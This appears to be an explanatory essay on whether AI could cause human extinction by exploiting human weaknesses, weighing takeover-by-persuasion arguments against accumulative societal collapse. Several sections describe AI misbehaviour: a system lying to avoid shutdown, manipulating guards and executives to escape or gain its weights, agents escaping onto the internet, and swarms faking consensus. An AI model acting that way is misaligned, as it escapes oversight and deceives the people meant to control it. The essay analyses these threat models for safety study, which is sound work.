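# Could AI cause human extinction by exploiting human weaknesses? The near-term and long-term cases

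## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) already influences what people believe, buy and fear, and some researchers think this influence could one day contribute to human extinction. Their argument differs from the familiar one about machines that outfight humanity, because a system that can exploit people's weaknesses might not need to match their strengths. The technology critic Tristan Harris presented an early version of this argument to the US Senate Commerce Committee. He said that people had worried about the point at which technology would overwhelm human strengths, but "we missed this earlier point when technology hacks human weaknesses". Harris warned of catastrophe, which is a much looser term than extinction.

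The question of whether AI could cause human extinction by exploiting human weaknesses has two parts. The first is whether such exploitation could lead, by any believable series of steps, to the end of the species. The second is how the case for catastrophe within the next few years compares with the case for catastrophe later. Someone can believe that extinction is possible this way and still think that the dangerous systems are decades away, while someone else can be sure that manipulation will never kill everybody and still expect it to wreck a few democracies by 2030. The two parts also need different evidence. When a pensioner loses her savings to a scam that uses a cloned voice, her case shows that AI can harm people through their weaknesses, but not whether this kind of harm could lead to extinction.

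### Extinction and lesser catastrophes

Human extinction means the death of every human being. Existential catastrophe is a broader term that also includes any other permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could become. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) divides it into four classes: humanity dies out, survives but never reaches the technology it could have had, reaches it in a form that is bad beyond repair, or reaches it in good shape and then ruins its prospects. A global catastrophe is serious harm to human well-being worldwide from which recovery remains possible. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sets the threshold for what it calls catastrophic risk at roughly a tenth of the world's population affected.

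An example shows how the three terms differ. Suppose a government uses AI to fill every channel with propaganda and identify dissenters, and comes to rule the whole world. If the regime falls after ten years, the world has suffered a global catastrophe but not an existential one, even if millions died. Bostrom made the same judgement about a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade in an earlier article, *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought it would be extremely horrible, but that humanity could eventually recover from it. If nobody can ever remove the regime, the catastrophe is existential, even though billions of people are still alive. It becomes extinction only if everyone dies.

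Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, observed that it is not completely clear what existential catastrophe, the middle category, means, and asked, among other things, whether to define it by lost potential or by lost expected value. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat permanent disempowerment as a separate endpoint, in which people lose all meaningful influence over the course of civilisation and any realistic way of regaining it, possibly while living in comfort. An argument that ends in permanent disempowerment may be a good argument for existential catastrophe, but it is not an argument for extinction.

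Extinction is also harder to reach than the scale of a disaster might suggest. A disaster that killed 99 per cent of today's population would leave some 80 million people, about as many as live in Germany. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people are widely dispersed and live in different circumstances, so anyone who predicts extinction has to show not only that AI could cause severe disruption but also why intervention, adaptation and survival would all fail. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, thought the difference between a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and one that kills everyone was far greater than the difference between peace and the lesser war, because only the war that kills everyone would end human history.

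### Persuasion, manipulation and what they work on

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether honestly or not. A chatbot persuades when it explains to a believer in a 9/11 conspiracy theory that burning jet fuel can weaken steel without melting it. A salesman's lie about a car's mileage is also persuasion. Manipulation means influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding. The two categories overlap, and the salesman's lie belongs to both. Other examples of manipulation are a writing assistant whose suggestions favour one side of a debate without the writer noticing, and a video service that draws a viewer so far into a long series that stopping would feel like wasting the hours already spent.

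Scholars do not agree on where manipulation begins. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found that existing definitions use four criteria: the influencer's incentive, its intent, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. Harm is an awkward test because influence can bypass people's reasoning and still have good results. For example, making donation the default on an organ-donor form raises registrations because most people leave the form unchanged, and many would call the result good even though nobody reasoned their way to it. Covertness is a better test for judging danger, because people who do not know they are being influenced can neither consent nor resist.

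Requiring covertness has drawbacks, though. Some definitions leave it out. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), for example, counts any message that exploits cognitive biases to change opinion as manipulation. Under that definition, a false countdown clock on a booking site manipulates even customers who see through it, whereas a definition that requires covertness would exclude them. Covertness is also hard to measure, as Carroll and colleagues admit, because asking people whether a system changed their behaviour may prompt them to say yes.

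Manipulation, however it is defined, depends on a vulnerability in the person being manipulated. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes it as influence that exploits vulnerabilities in how people make judgements, whereas persuasion can work through reasons that a person consciously weighs. A psychological vulnerability is a trait or state that makes someone easier to influence or harm. Examples include loneliness in a man who has only an app to talk to in the evening, grief in a widow who longs to hear her husband's voice, and a tendency to delusion in a user who already half believes that strangers are following him and finds a chatbot that agrees.

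A social vulnerability is a feature of a society that makes it easier to disrupt. For example, if most people get their news through one messaging service, anyone who can flood that service can reach most of the population. Even a crude forged recording of an election official can be persuasive if half the voters already believe that the other half cheats. This use of "vulnerability" comes from disaster research. *Understanding disaster risk*, on the United Nations' risk-reduction site PreventionWeb, applies the term to communities and systems as well as to individuals.

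Harm done through psychological vulnerabilities adds up person by person, so large-scale harm requires many victims. But a society can also fail when only a few people are deceived, if those people run the power grid or count the votes.

### Who or what does the exploiting

These weaknesses can be exploited in three ways. The first is misuse, in which a person uses AI to harm others, as when a fraudster clones a voice or a state agency runs a thousand fake commentators. In these cases the AI may work exactly as its makers designed it. The second is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues a goal that neither its developers nor its users intended. Such a system might, for instance, lie to the engineer who is about to switch it off. The third is through an ordinary commercial product whose developer trained it to hold people's attention. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare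 and colleagues, 2026), a government-commissioned review of the evidence, makes much the same distinctions.

The commercial case needs the most explanation, because nobody in it wants to hurt anyone. In training, a developer rewards a system for a measurable result, such as minutes of use, and the system learns to do whatever raises the score. If flattery keeps lonely people talking, the training favours flattery. Carroll and colleagues add that it also matters how long a period the system optimises over. A recommender cannot addict a user with one video, but a recommender that learns to maximise viewing over months has many small chances to shift the user's habits.

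Weaponisation in the strict sense is the deliberate use of vulnerabilities against people, and only the fraudster and the system with its own goal engage in it. Safety engineers have a similar concept, the threat, which Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) define in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* as a hazard with intent to exploit a vulnerability. Carroll and colleagues define intent in a way that can apply to a machine without any claim about its inner life. Under their definition, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as planning how that behaviour will affect its objective.

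Some cases are borderline. A company may discover that its companion app makes isolated users more isolated, but leave it running because the revenue is good. Carroll and colleagues cite a view on which a human manipulator need only intend some aim and be reckless about the means, which would fit the company fairly well. This still isn't weaponisation, because the company does not set out to use its customers' loneliness against them. The distinction matters in practice because a harmful by-product should shrink when the developer changes what it rewards, while a fraudster, or a system with its own goal, will look for another way to exploit people.

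### The risk formula

Hendrycks and Mazeika borrow a formula from general risk analysis:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

Hazard stands for how severe and common the source of danger is, exposure for how much people or things come into contact with it, and vulnerability for how susceptible they are to damage from it. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the equation notional and say the multiplication sign only means that the factors interact. They give the example of a car crash, where a driver can reduce the hazard by slowing down, exposure by choosing safer roads, or vulnerability by wearing a seatbelt.

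Take a scam aimed at isolated people, in which a caller uses a cloned voice to pose as a grandchild who needs bail money. The hazard is the number of such calls and how convincing they are. Exposure is the number of isolated people the callers reach. Vulnerability is the chance that a person who answers will pay, which is presumably higher for someone who has nobody nearby to ask. Suppose, using invented figures, that a gang makes 100,000 calls, isolated people answer 30 per cent of them, and one in a hundred of those people pays, which gives 300 victims. Halving any one of the three numbers halves the total, so the voice-cloning company, the telephone network and a family that agrees on a password can each reduce the number of victims.

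The arithmetic assumes that the gang dials at random. A gang that uses AI to search social media for the recently widowed will reach fewer people and rob more of them, because it has chosen its targets by their vulnerability. The three terms are then no longer independent. Weaponisation adds this deliberate choice of vulnerable targets, which is absent from an ordinary hazard such as a flood.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also give an extended version, which divides the product by the ability to cope. A bank that refunds victims raises that ability and lowers the risk. After extinction nobody is left to cope, so the divisor is zero, and they conclude that the risk of such events is "limitlessly great". That conclusion is somewhat suspect because, although it reflects that extinction is irreversible, it assigns the same infinite risk to a likely extinction and a wildly improbable one, so it cannot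 help anyone choose between them.

Benthall (2026), a sceptic, asked in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* what each term in the formula refers to when people warn that AI could kill everyone. The exposure is all human life from some date in the next decade onwards, but the hazard is unclear. If AI helps somebody design a supervirus, for example, the virus does the killing, and biologists would have to judge whether such a virus is feasible. Benthall infers that much of the alarm about AI ought to be alarm about pandemics and nuclear weapons.

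The inference goes a little too far, since a cause need not be the last one in the chain, and a technology that makes the virus cheaper to build does raise the hazard. But Benthall's demand is fair, especially for manipulation, which kills almost nobody directly. An argument that AI could cause extinction by exploiting human weaknesses has to name both what would kill people and whom the AI would have to influence to bring that about.

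### Two meanings of "near-term" and "long-term"

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, showed that researchers use "near-term" and "long-term" to make several distinctions at once. People tend to call an issue near-term if it arises now, from existing AI, and has immediate effects that are fairly well understood. They tend to call it long-term if it arises far in the future, from much more advanced AI, and has speculative effects that are very large and lasting. Prunkl and Whittlestone separated four dimensions: how capable the AI is, how far ahead its impacts reach, how certain they are, and how extreme. All four are matters of degree, and an issue can be high on one and low on another.

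Conflating them has led people to argue about different things without realizing it. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with survey data showing that experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on it arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two sides really disagreed about whether work on the problem today was important and likely to achieve anything.

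"Near-term" and "long-term" have two meanings that matter most for the question of extinction. They can describe when the harm occurs, or when the people whose interests count are alive. The second meaning is a moral one. Some hold that we owe more to people alive today than to those who will live later, while longtermism makes a key priority of influencing the long-term future for the better. The two meanings are independent. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that estimate, for the next ten years, from a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, and Brown (2026), in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, describes people in the industry who think extinction could come within the decade. Extinction that soon would be near-term in the first sense, but a longtermist would count most of the loss as falling on people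 who would otherwise have lived centuries from now. Someone who cares only about people alive today also has ample reason to worry about it.

The reverse is just as possible. An AI takeover in 2060 would be a distant event, but it would harm many people who are in school today.

Existing systems can also have distant consequences. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) discusses risk factors, which are states of affairs that make an existential catastrophe more likely without being one themselves. If today's recommender systems wear down public trust, for example, people might ignore warnings in a pandemic thirty years from now. In 2020 it was still natural to call extinction a "long-term" risk, because the AI that might cause it seemed far off. Now that people in the industry talk about such AI being ten years away, it is safer to use "soon" and "later"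 for the date of the harm, and "present people" and "future people" for the people whose interests are being considered.

There are three main positions on whether AI could end humanity by exploiting human weaknesses. Some researchers argue that a sufficiently capable AI could gain lasting control by manipulating the people who are supposed to control it. Others fear that many smaller manipulations, rather than a single seizure of power, will weaken societies until they can no longer govern themselves or withstand a shock. Sceptics accept that AI manipulation does harm but deny that it threatens human survival. They can cite the RAND scientist Michael Vermeer, who argued in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that no route to human extinction would be easy for an AI.

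## The case that AI could gain control by manipulating people

The argument that AI could take control by manipulating people began with a thought experiment about a very capable AI on a sealed computer that can only exchange text with one person. The AI cannot reach a network or another machine, but the person can, so the seal offers little protection if the AI can persuade them to let it out. Later versions of the argument dropped the assumption that the AI is confined, and then most of the claims that sounded like mind control.

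### From the AI box to today's chatbots

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superhuman AI, turned this idea into a game in 2002. One player acts as the AI and the other as the gatekeeper. They chat by text for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper wins by refusing to let the AI out. The AI player may say anything except offers of real money or real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words that release the AI does not count. Yudkowsky played the AI twice that year, promising to pay the gatekeeper $10 the first time and $20 the second if he failed to get out. According to *AI in a box*, by the forum user Arepo (2011), both gatekeepers released him, although one had thought this unlikely and the other had not thought it possible.

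Yudkowsky himself called these results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Gatekeepers who gave in lost only a few dollars and some pride, and because the players agree never to reveal what they said, nobody else can judge whether the winning argument would work on a guard with more at stake. Still, other players have since repeated the result, and one of them wrote it up as *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. The games suggest that people who feel sure no words could move them are sometimes wrong. A real AI might also be able to choose whom to approach. Yudkowsky's rules fixed a single gatekeeper, but he remarked that where security was lax, a real system could get out by persuading a night janitor with a mobile phone.

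Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists social manipulation as one of six "superpowers" that would help an AI take over the world. The others are improving its own intelligence, strategy, hacking, technological research and economic productivity. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 8*, an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. In Bostrom's scenario, manipulation matters most during a period of secret preparation, when the AI hides how capable it has become, talks its guards into giving it internet access and recruits people to do its physical work. He thought one pliable accomplice would probably be enough.

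Others then asked whether the danger could come from AI much less capable than a superintelligence. In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) pointed out that persuasion does not require general intelligence, so AI could become much better at it before matching people at everything else. He expected progress to be slow and defences to improve, but worried that even a modest decline in how well people reason together would make society slower to notice the other dangers of AI.

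A year later, Beth Barnes put numbers on the idea in *Risks from AI persuasion*. Barnes defined "highly competent persuasion" by a test in which a person is warned that an AI may lie and can fake videos, then talks to it for as long as they like. The AI passes if there is about an even chance that the person then trusts it above all other sources for the next few days. Barnes gave a 15 per cent chance that this would become feasible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. She gave 30 per cent each to two milder cases: a companion as influential as a charismatic and opinionated partner, and an assistant that its user trusts to filter the news. Barnes described these figures as "very made-up", and judged persuasion, as a separate problem, to be perhaps a tenth as serious as the standard worry about misaligned AI.

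In October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence, in a post reproduced in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026). He gave no reasons, but much of the later argument depends on this order of events.

### Linch's premises

In December 2026 a writer at the research organisation Forethought set the argument out step by step. The premises of Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, are roughly these:

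1. AI persuasion is already well within the human range.
2. It can go well beyond the best human level, and is reasonably likely to do so soon.
3. Many of the earliest and likeliest routes to AI takeover depend heavily on superhuman persuasion.
4. Persuasion at or above the best human level can be catastrophic even if no AI takes over.

Linch concludes that persuasion is among the most important AI capabilities to worry about, whereas many people in AI safety treat it as one item on a long list. Linch's definition of persuasion includes lies, selective truths, flattery that nobody planned, and changes in what people expect of one another, but not crude threats or simple bribes. For example, a general who would never join a coup alone might join one after hearing that all the other generals support it, and if enough generals hear this, it becomes true.

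Linch sorts persuaders into rough tiers: the median person, the median professional at their own job (such as a salesperson closing a sale), and the best humans in each field (such as Zhou Enlai in diplomacy or Bill Clinton in face-to-face politics). In this argument, "superhuman" persuasion only means being meaningfully better than that top tier on several important dimensions. It does not require a hypnotic "exploit", an input that would hijack a mind as malicious code hijacks a program. People could go on thinking normally, and might simply like and trust the system more than they have ever trusted a politician.

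This lower bar makes the second premise easier to believe and the third harder. An AI with Bostrom's superpower could outmanoeuvre all of civilisation more or less by definition. But an AI somewhat more persuasive than Clinton could not be sure of doing so, since Clinton failed to get a health-care plan through Congress even at the height of his powers.

The first premise is the safest. In an earlier article, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) weighed experiments in which AI systems beat expert human persuaders against the scarcity of visible effects in the world. Linch gave more weight to the real-world evidence and placed current AI's overall persuasive ability between that of the median person and the median professional. One reason, added in December, is that sales, marketing and similar trades have adopted AI at about the normal rate for office work,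 far more slowly than programmers have. If AI already did most of a persuader's job at a professional level, one would expect these trades to adopt it quickly.

The premise holds on either reading, because both put AI within the human range. If AI is already as good as champion debaters, a small improvement would make it superhuman, at least at debating. But if it is closer to an average salesperson, it would need a very large improvement in a short time for the second premise to hold.

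### Why persuasion might not stop at the best human level

People who expect AI to become better than any human at manipulation usually argue from its progress in other skills. *The Problem* (Bensinger et al., 2025), an introduction to AI extinction risk published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the example of the board game Go. Within about a year, AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. The level of the best human players was not a natural stopping point.

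Go is an unusually favourable example, though, because every game ends in a clear win or loss and a program can play itself millions of times overnight. A persuader rarely gets such a clear result. Barnes noted that developers can easily ask people what they think straight after a conversation, but that the answers may not match what people really believe or what they will do next month. But she also calculated that, at $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations with human volunteers, far more than any human negotiator learns from. Follow-up surveys could pick up some of the lasting effects.

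Time may matter even more than skill. Barnes thought that what mainly limits persuasion today is the amount of personal attention a persuader can give. Canvassers get a few minutes on a doorstep and usually change little, while friends and partners probably change a great deal over the years. An AI that a person consults every day has the partner's kind of access, and it can hold that position with millions of people at once. Many copies of one system could also coordinate. Imagine nine board members who must decide whether to suspend an AI that all of them use for advice. Nine copies could talk to all of them on the same evening, each drawing on years of that member's messages, and pool whatever they learned. (The board's best defence would be equally simple: its members could compare notes.)

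An AI could do nearly all of this without lying. *Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that the easiest way to get someone to do something is to find an action that really does benefit them and show them the evidence. Binder compares such a persuader to a share dealer, who makes money by arranging trades that leave both buyer and seller better off. A sufficiently intelligent AI could be superhumanly good at spotting such bargains, so honest persuasion sets a minimum for what it could achieve, and Binder thinks this minimum is probably well above human level. The post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* suggests that a persuasive AI may be less like a salesman than an adviser whom people have every reason to believe, because its advice has nearly always been good. The danger would then be that the AI occasionally gives advice that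 serves its own goal instead of the user's, when people may have stopped checking.

This counts as manipulation if people are unaware of the goal behind the advice, even when every statement is true. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) observes that the line between manipulation and honest advice is blurred in practice, because a persuader can mislead just by choosing which facts to mention.

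There are also good arguments against this view, the oldest of which appeals to evolution. Our ancestors gained from manipulating others and from resisting manipulation, so Barnes reasoned that we should not expect many easy ways to manipulate people to remain undiscovered. The CIA's MKUltra programme looked for some and found little. A reply to the post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* adds that persuading others has long affected reproductive success, which suggests that humans are already fairly close to their best at it. A persuasive AI would also face I/O limits, meaning limits on what a system can take in and put out. *Levels of superpersuasion* compares such an AI with a brilliant chess program that is allowed only half its pieces and so loses to a mediocre player. If an AI can say only 500 words, there may be no 500 words that would make an ordinary person do something terrible,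 however intelligent the AI is. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that there are limits to how well any intelligence could predict a human brain.

These objections work well against the idea of a magic phrase that makes a guard obey, but less well against Linch's argument, which does not rely on one. Evolution prepared people to distrust strangers who want something, but an AI that gives someone helpful advice every day is not much like a stranger. Nor does a con artist need to predict a victim's brain, because he can watch how the victim reacts and adjust. *Levels of superpersuasion* considers it unlikely that AI would get beyond something like a charismatic leader who could tailor himself to every follower or appear in huge numbers at once, but such a leader would already be superhuman in Linch's sense. So the claim that AI can surpass the most persuasive humans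 looks strong, but the claim that it will do so soon is much less certain, since it rests mostly on how fast AI has improved at other things.

### What an AI would need from people

An AI system runs on computers that somebody else owns. It has no body, and it cannot hold property or sign a contract in its own name. If it had a goal that its owners opposed, it would have to rely on people for much of what it needed, at least at first.

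An AI seeking control would need resources, chiefly money and computing power, and access, such as a password, a door pass or permission to connect to a network. The most valuable access might be to its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copied them elsewhere would put the system beyond its developer's control. In a talk called *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Anna Gausen described influence over people as a critical juncture in many other risks, including theft of the weights and loss of control.

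An AI could obtain physical labour fairly easily. In February 2026 two founders launched RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents can hire people for errands, and Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'* reported that nearly 600,000 people had signed up. But Gizmodo's *Rent-a-Human Site Lets AI Agents Hire an IRL Set of Opposable Thumbs* counted about a thousand willing workers for every customer and doubted that AI agents had set the tasks on their own. Still, an AI with money could hire someone to collect a parcel without being especially persuasive. It would need to be persuasive, or at least have a good cover story, to hire someone for a job they would refuse if they understood it.

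A system in this position would also need protection from being switched off. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, think users might provide it. On the book's website, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* describes how many users demanded GPT-4o back after OpenAI withdrew the model, which was known for flattering them. Their reaction surprised researchers at the company. GPT-4o had not tried to recruit supporters, and Yudkowsky and Soares ask what a more capable system could do if it tried. That is a fair question, although complaining about a withdrawn product takes far less commitment than defending it against one's own government.

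Allies in institutions could help an AI far more than angry customers could. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* proposes the leaders of AI companies as the first targets, because whoever controls their systems already has enormous leverage. This partly answers the worry about Clinton. An AI would not have to win over Congress if it could win over a few executives who already relied on its advice, and a slight edge over human advisers might be enough to persuade them.

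A commenter on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* was unconvinced, and asked what catastrophic actions an AI would talk people into that human advisers would not have anyway. The commenter also expected developers to restrict what their systems say on the biggest questions, such as whether AI is misaligned. The objection has some merit, because powerful people have always had bad advisers. But human advisers have competing interests and tend to expose one another. If most of the executives in an industry took advice from copies of one system, that check would be much weaker.

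### Whether persuasion would come first

The main difficulty with the third premise is that an AI may be able to get what it needs without persuading anyone. In Bostrom's own scenario, hacking or money could achieve much of what persuasion would. The events of 2026 also point towards hacking. In its list of the year's incidents, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes AI agents at OpenAI that escaped onto the internet and broke into other companies, but only one similar case, at Anthropic, in which an AI deceived people to get its way.

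An AI takeover means lasting control, and any AI depends on power stations and chip factories that people run. Until machines can do that work, an AI that has escaped by hacking still has to keep people cooperating, or at least keep them from noticing what is going on. Persuasion therefore seems more important for keeping control than for escaping, and it should matter less as robots take over physical work.

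Linch wrote most of the December article before METR, an independent evaluator, reported in November on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In a note at the top, Linch now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive, or be used, before AI research is fully automated. Linch also leans towards treating a pause in AI development as the higher priority.

This concession weakens the argument because the case for concentrating on persuasion, rather than on slowing AI down in general, would be much weaker if automated research came first. Barnes had already noted that persuasion matters as a separate danger mainly if it comes well before AI that can plan strategically. With automated research, AI systems could improve AI at everything in quick succession, including hacking, weapons design and persuasion. Manipulation would then be one tool among many, and Altman's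 predicted order would be wrong or would hold only briefly. The overall danger would be no smaller, and might be greater, because society would have less time to learn to resist a superhuman persuader before facing one.

Manipulation would still have some role even if AI automated research, because the system would be working inside a company whose staff could stop it. If it had a goal of its own, it would first have to keep a few hundred well-informed people confident that everything was going well.

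### Catastrophe without a takeover

The fourth premise depends less on timing, because Linch applies it both to AI that matches the best human persuaders and to AI that surpasses them. Linch gives two examples: AI could cause people to handle the arrival of superhuman AI badly by leading them to believe false things, or it could lock in preferences that people would have rejected after more careful thought. *Partial value takeover without world takeover* develops the second idea and suggests that AI systems with unusual values could shape the future by slowly changing human values.

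People could also misuse AI to seize power themselves. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that a few senior officials in a government or an AI project might get exclusive access to superhuman abilities, including persuasion, and build up their power until they could stage a coup.

The severity of these outcomes is harder to judge. A coup would be an existential catastrophe only if nobody could ever undo it. The slow change of values is harder still to assess, because people have always influenced each other's values, and there is no agreed way to tell a corrupted value from a new one. Neither outcome involves extinction on its own. False beliefs could contribute to extinction more directly if they led a government to dismiss a warning about a dangerous system while there was still time to shut it down.

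## The case that manipulation could break societies from within

Manipulation could do lasting damage even if no AI system ever seeks power for itself. Governments, parties or movements might use AI to divide a rival country, keep a ruler in office or destroy people's trust in shared facts. The damage could also be unintended, with many smaller harms from AI adding up until a society could no longer cope with a crisis it would once have survived. The AI in these scenarios can be fairly ordinary, which makes them easier to believe than a takeover by a superhuman persuader. But they need more steps to reach an existential catastrophe, and most stop short of extinction.

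### Swarms and false majorities

Governments have long tried to manipulate public opinion in other countries, but this used to take many people. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian state-backed operation, ran fake accounts on Twitter in 2016, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) argues that cost and slowness limited such operations, and that AI could remove both limits.

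They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time to how people respond, need very little human oversight, and can work across several platforms. An older botnet might post the same slogan from a thousand accounts, and a platform could catch it because independent people rarely write the same thing at the same moment. A swarm could give each account its own hobbies, slang and sleeping hours. One account might chat about tomatoes in a town's gardening group for six months before mentioning that the local postal votes had looked odd.

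Swarms exploit people's habit of judging what is reasonable partly by what others seem to believe. The habit is usually sound, because fifty neighbours who independently report a smell of gas are probably right. Fifty personas run by one operator look like fifty independent people, but they are no better evidence than a single anonymous letter. Schroeder and colleagues call this false appearance of agreement synthetic consensus. People persuaded by it may repeat the claim themselves, gradually adding real believers to the false majority.

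An operator could also use a swarm to drive groups apart by telling each a different story in its own style of speech, or to harass a journalist with seemingly spontaneous abuse until she leaves public life. Getting caught may even help the operator, because once people learn that many of the voices online are fake, they start to doubt the genuine ones, and anyone can dismiss a real critic as a bot. In the most extreme case Schroeder and colleagues describe, a swarm spreads small doubts about the electoral commission, the courts and the statistics office until voters will accept an "emergency" government that postpones the election.

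Schroeder and colleagues say these things may happen, especially where platforms reward engagement over authenticity. They note that people may move to smaller communities or rely more on verified news, and that platforms would lose money if disgusted users left. But they doubt that well-meaning swarms could simply cancel out malicious ones, because outrage spreads further than civility and honest campaigners cannot impersonate people. The individual mechanisms are believable, and some are already in use, but it is much less clear whether they could bring down a healthy democracy.

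### Why lasting tyranny counts as existential

A stolen election is a serious harm, but the losers can usually try again, and even a long dictatorship may leave humanity's prospects intact. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) describes a much worse outcome, the unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but locks itself into a terrible form. In a passage that appears in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Ord judges a regime by humanity's prospects when it ends, as every regime eventually must. The regime was "a dark age in our story" if all of humanity's chances of success remain open, but entering it was an existential catastrophe if humanity is by then much more likely to collapse or die out than to recover.

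A tyranny meets this test only if it destroys almost all of humanity's potential, which no past tyranny did, however cruel or long-lasting. The economist Bryan Caplan, whose argument 80,000 Hours summarises, thinks totalitarian regimes have ended because foreign armies defeated them or because a leader died and the successors relaxed control, as Khrushchev did after Stalin. Successors did so partly because they could see that freer countries were doing better. If one totalitarian government ruled the world, or if every state were totalitarian, there would be no free country to defeat these regimes or to show their leaders that another system worked better.

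AI manipulation could help a dictatorship by hiding the alternatives to it. If every book, news report and tutor describes freedom as a disaster that humanity barely survived, even the dictator's heirs may believe it. But a ruler might need people to believe this less once machines could enforce obedience. Forethought warns that leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, so they would no longer have to win human supporters. Manipulation may therefore matter most while the ruler still depends on people who could refuse an order.

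Caplan puts the risk of perpetual totalitarianism at 5 per cent over the next thousand years. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, thinks the risk is much lower because most long-lasting tyrannies would not last forever. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, also rates a stable totalitarian regime spreading across the world as implausible, but calls persuasion tools a wild card that is hard to analyse. Martin's ratings are based on intuition, and Caplan's figure looks like a considered guess. None of these sources shows that such a regime is likely, but under Ord's test even a small chance of one belongs in a discussion of existential risk.

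### How smaller harms could add up

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh thinks AI could ruin humanity's prospects without any single decisive event. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts the usual "decisive" story, in which a superintelligent AI abruptly causes a catastrophe, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative story, less severe disruptions gradually weaken the systems people depend on, until a further event triggers an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares the process to climate change, where each emission seems minor.

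Her argument draws on systems analysis, which studies how connected parts affect one another. A disturbance starts in one place and spreads along the connections. It grows when other parts fail under the extra load, and may eventually push the whole system past a threshold into a different state. Electricity grids sometimes fail like this. When one power station fails, its neighbours take on its load, and any already near their limits may fail too.

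Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a "perfect storm" scenario set in 2040, when AI assistants and connected devices run much of daily life. She calls it MISTER, after the harms that build up: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

The first step is manipulation through deepfakes and personalised propaganda, which degrade public debate until rational discussion is almost impossible. Each success makes the next easier, because someone convinced by a fake video that newspapers lie will not use a newspaper to check the next video.

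Meanwhile, people become less secure. Criminals break into homes through smart fridges and mirrors, networks of hijacked devices attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Convincing fakes also appear in private messages, which people used to trust. A genuine warning about an attack then looks like last week's hoax, and many people will ignore it.

Governments respond with surveillance, and when citizens resist, governments watch them more closely. People start to censor themselves because somebody might be watching. This presumably also leaves officials less well informed, since frightened people seldom report that a policy is failing.

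In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the economy weakens society further. By 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth, and trade has split between an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one. People with no work and little to lose may be easier to recruit with a divisive story. Discriminatory profiling and the loss of privacy then discourage them from protesting, one of the ways they might have forced a government to change course.

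In one scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. People who have spent years absorbing propaganda about one another do not cooperate to restore order, and hospitals and communications begin to fail. Each government is too busy at home to help organise a response abroad, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Manipulation helps explain why people cannot recover from the blackout, although it does not cause it.

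Civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh responds to this objection by arguing that today's world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly Covid-19 became a global emergency. That is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but a weaker one to expect it to be permanent, since the world recovered from the pandemic. The scenario would end in extinction only if its wars or engineered pathogens killed everyone, and Kasirzadeh does not trace it that far.

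### A worked example of accumulation

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, gives a more general reason to expect such harms to compound, which is that some of them reduce a society's capacity to deal with the rest. Inequality can cause unrest and weaken the state, while repeated emergencies use up money and staff, as Covid did in Britain's health system. People whose wealth shields them from the damage may see little reason to act. Disinformation can prevent people from agreeing on what is wrong, which makes all the other problems harder to address.

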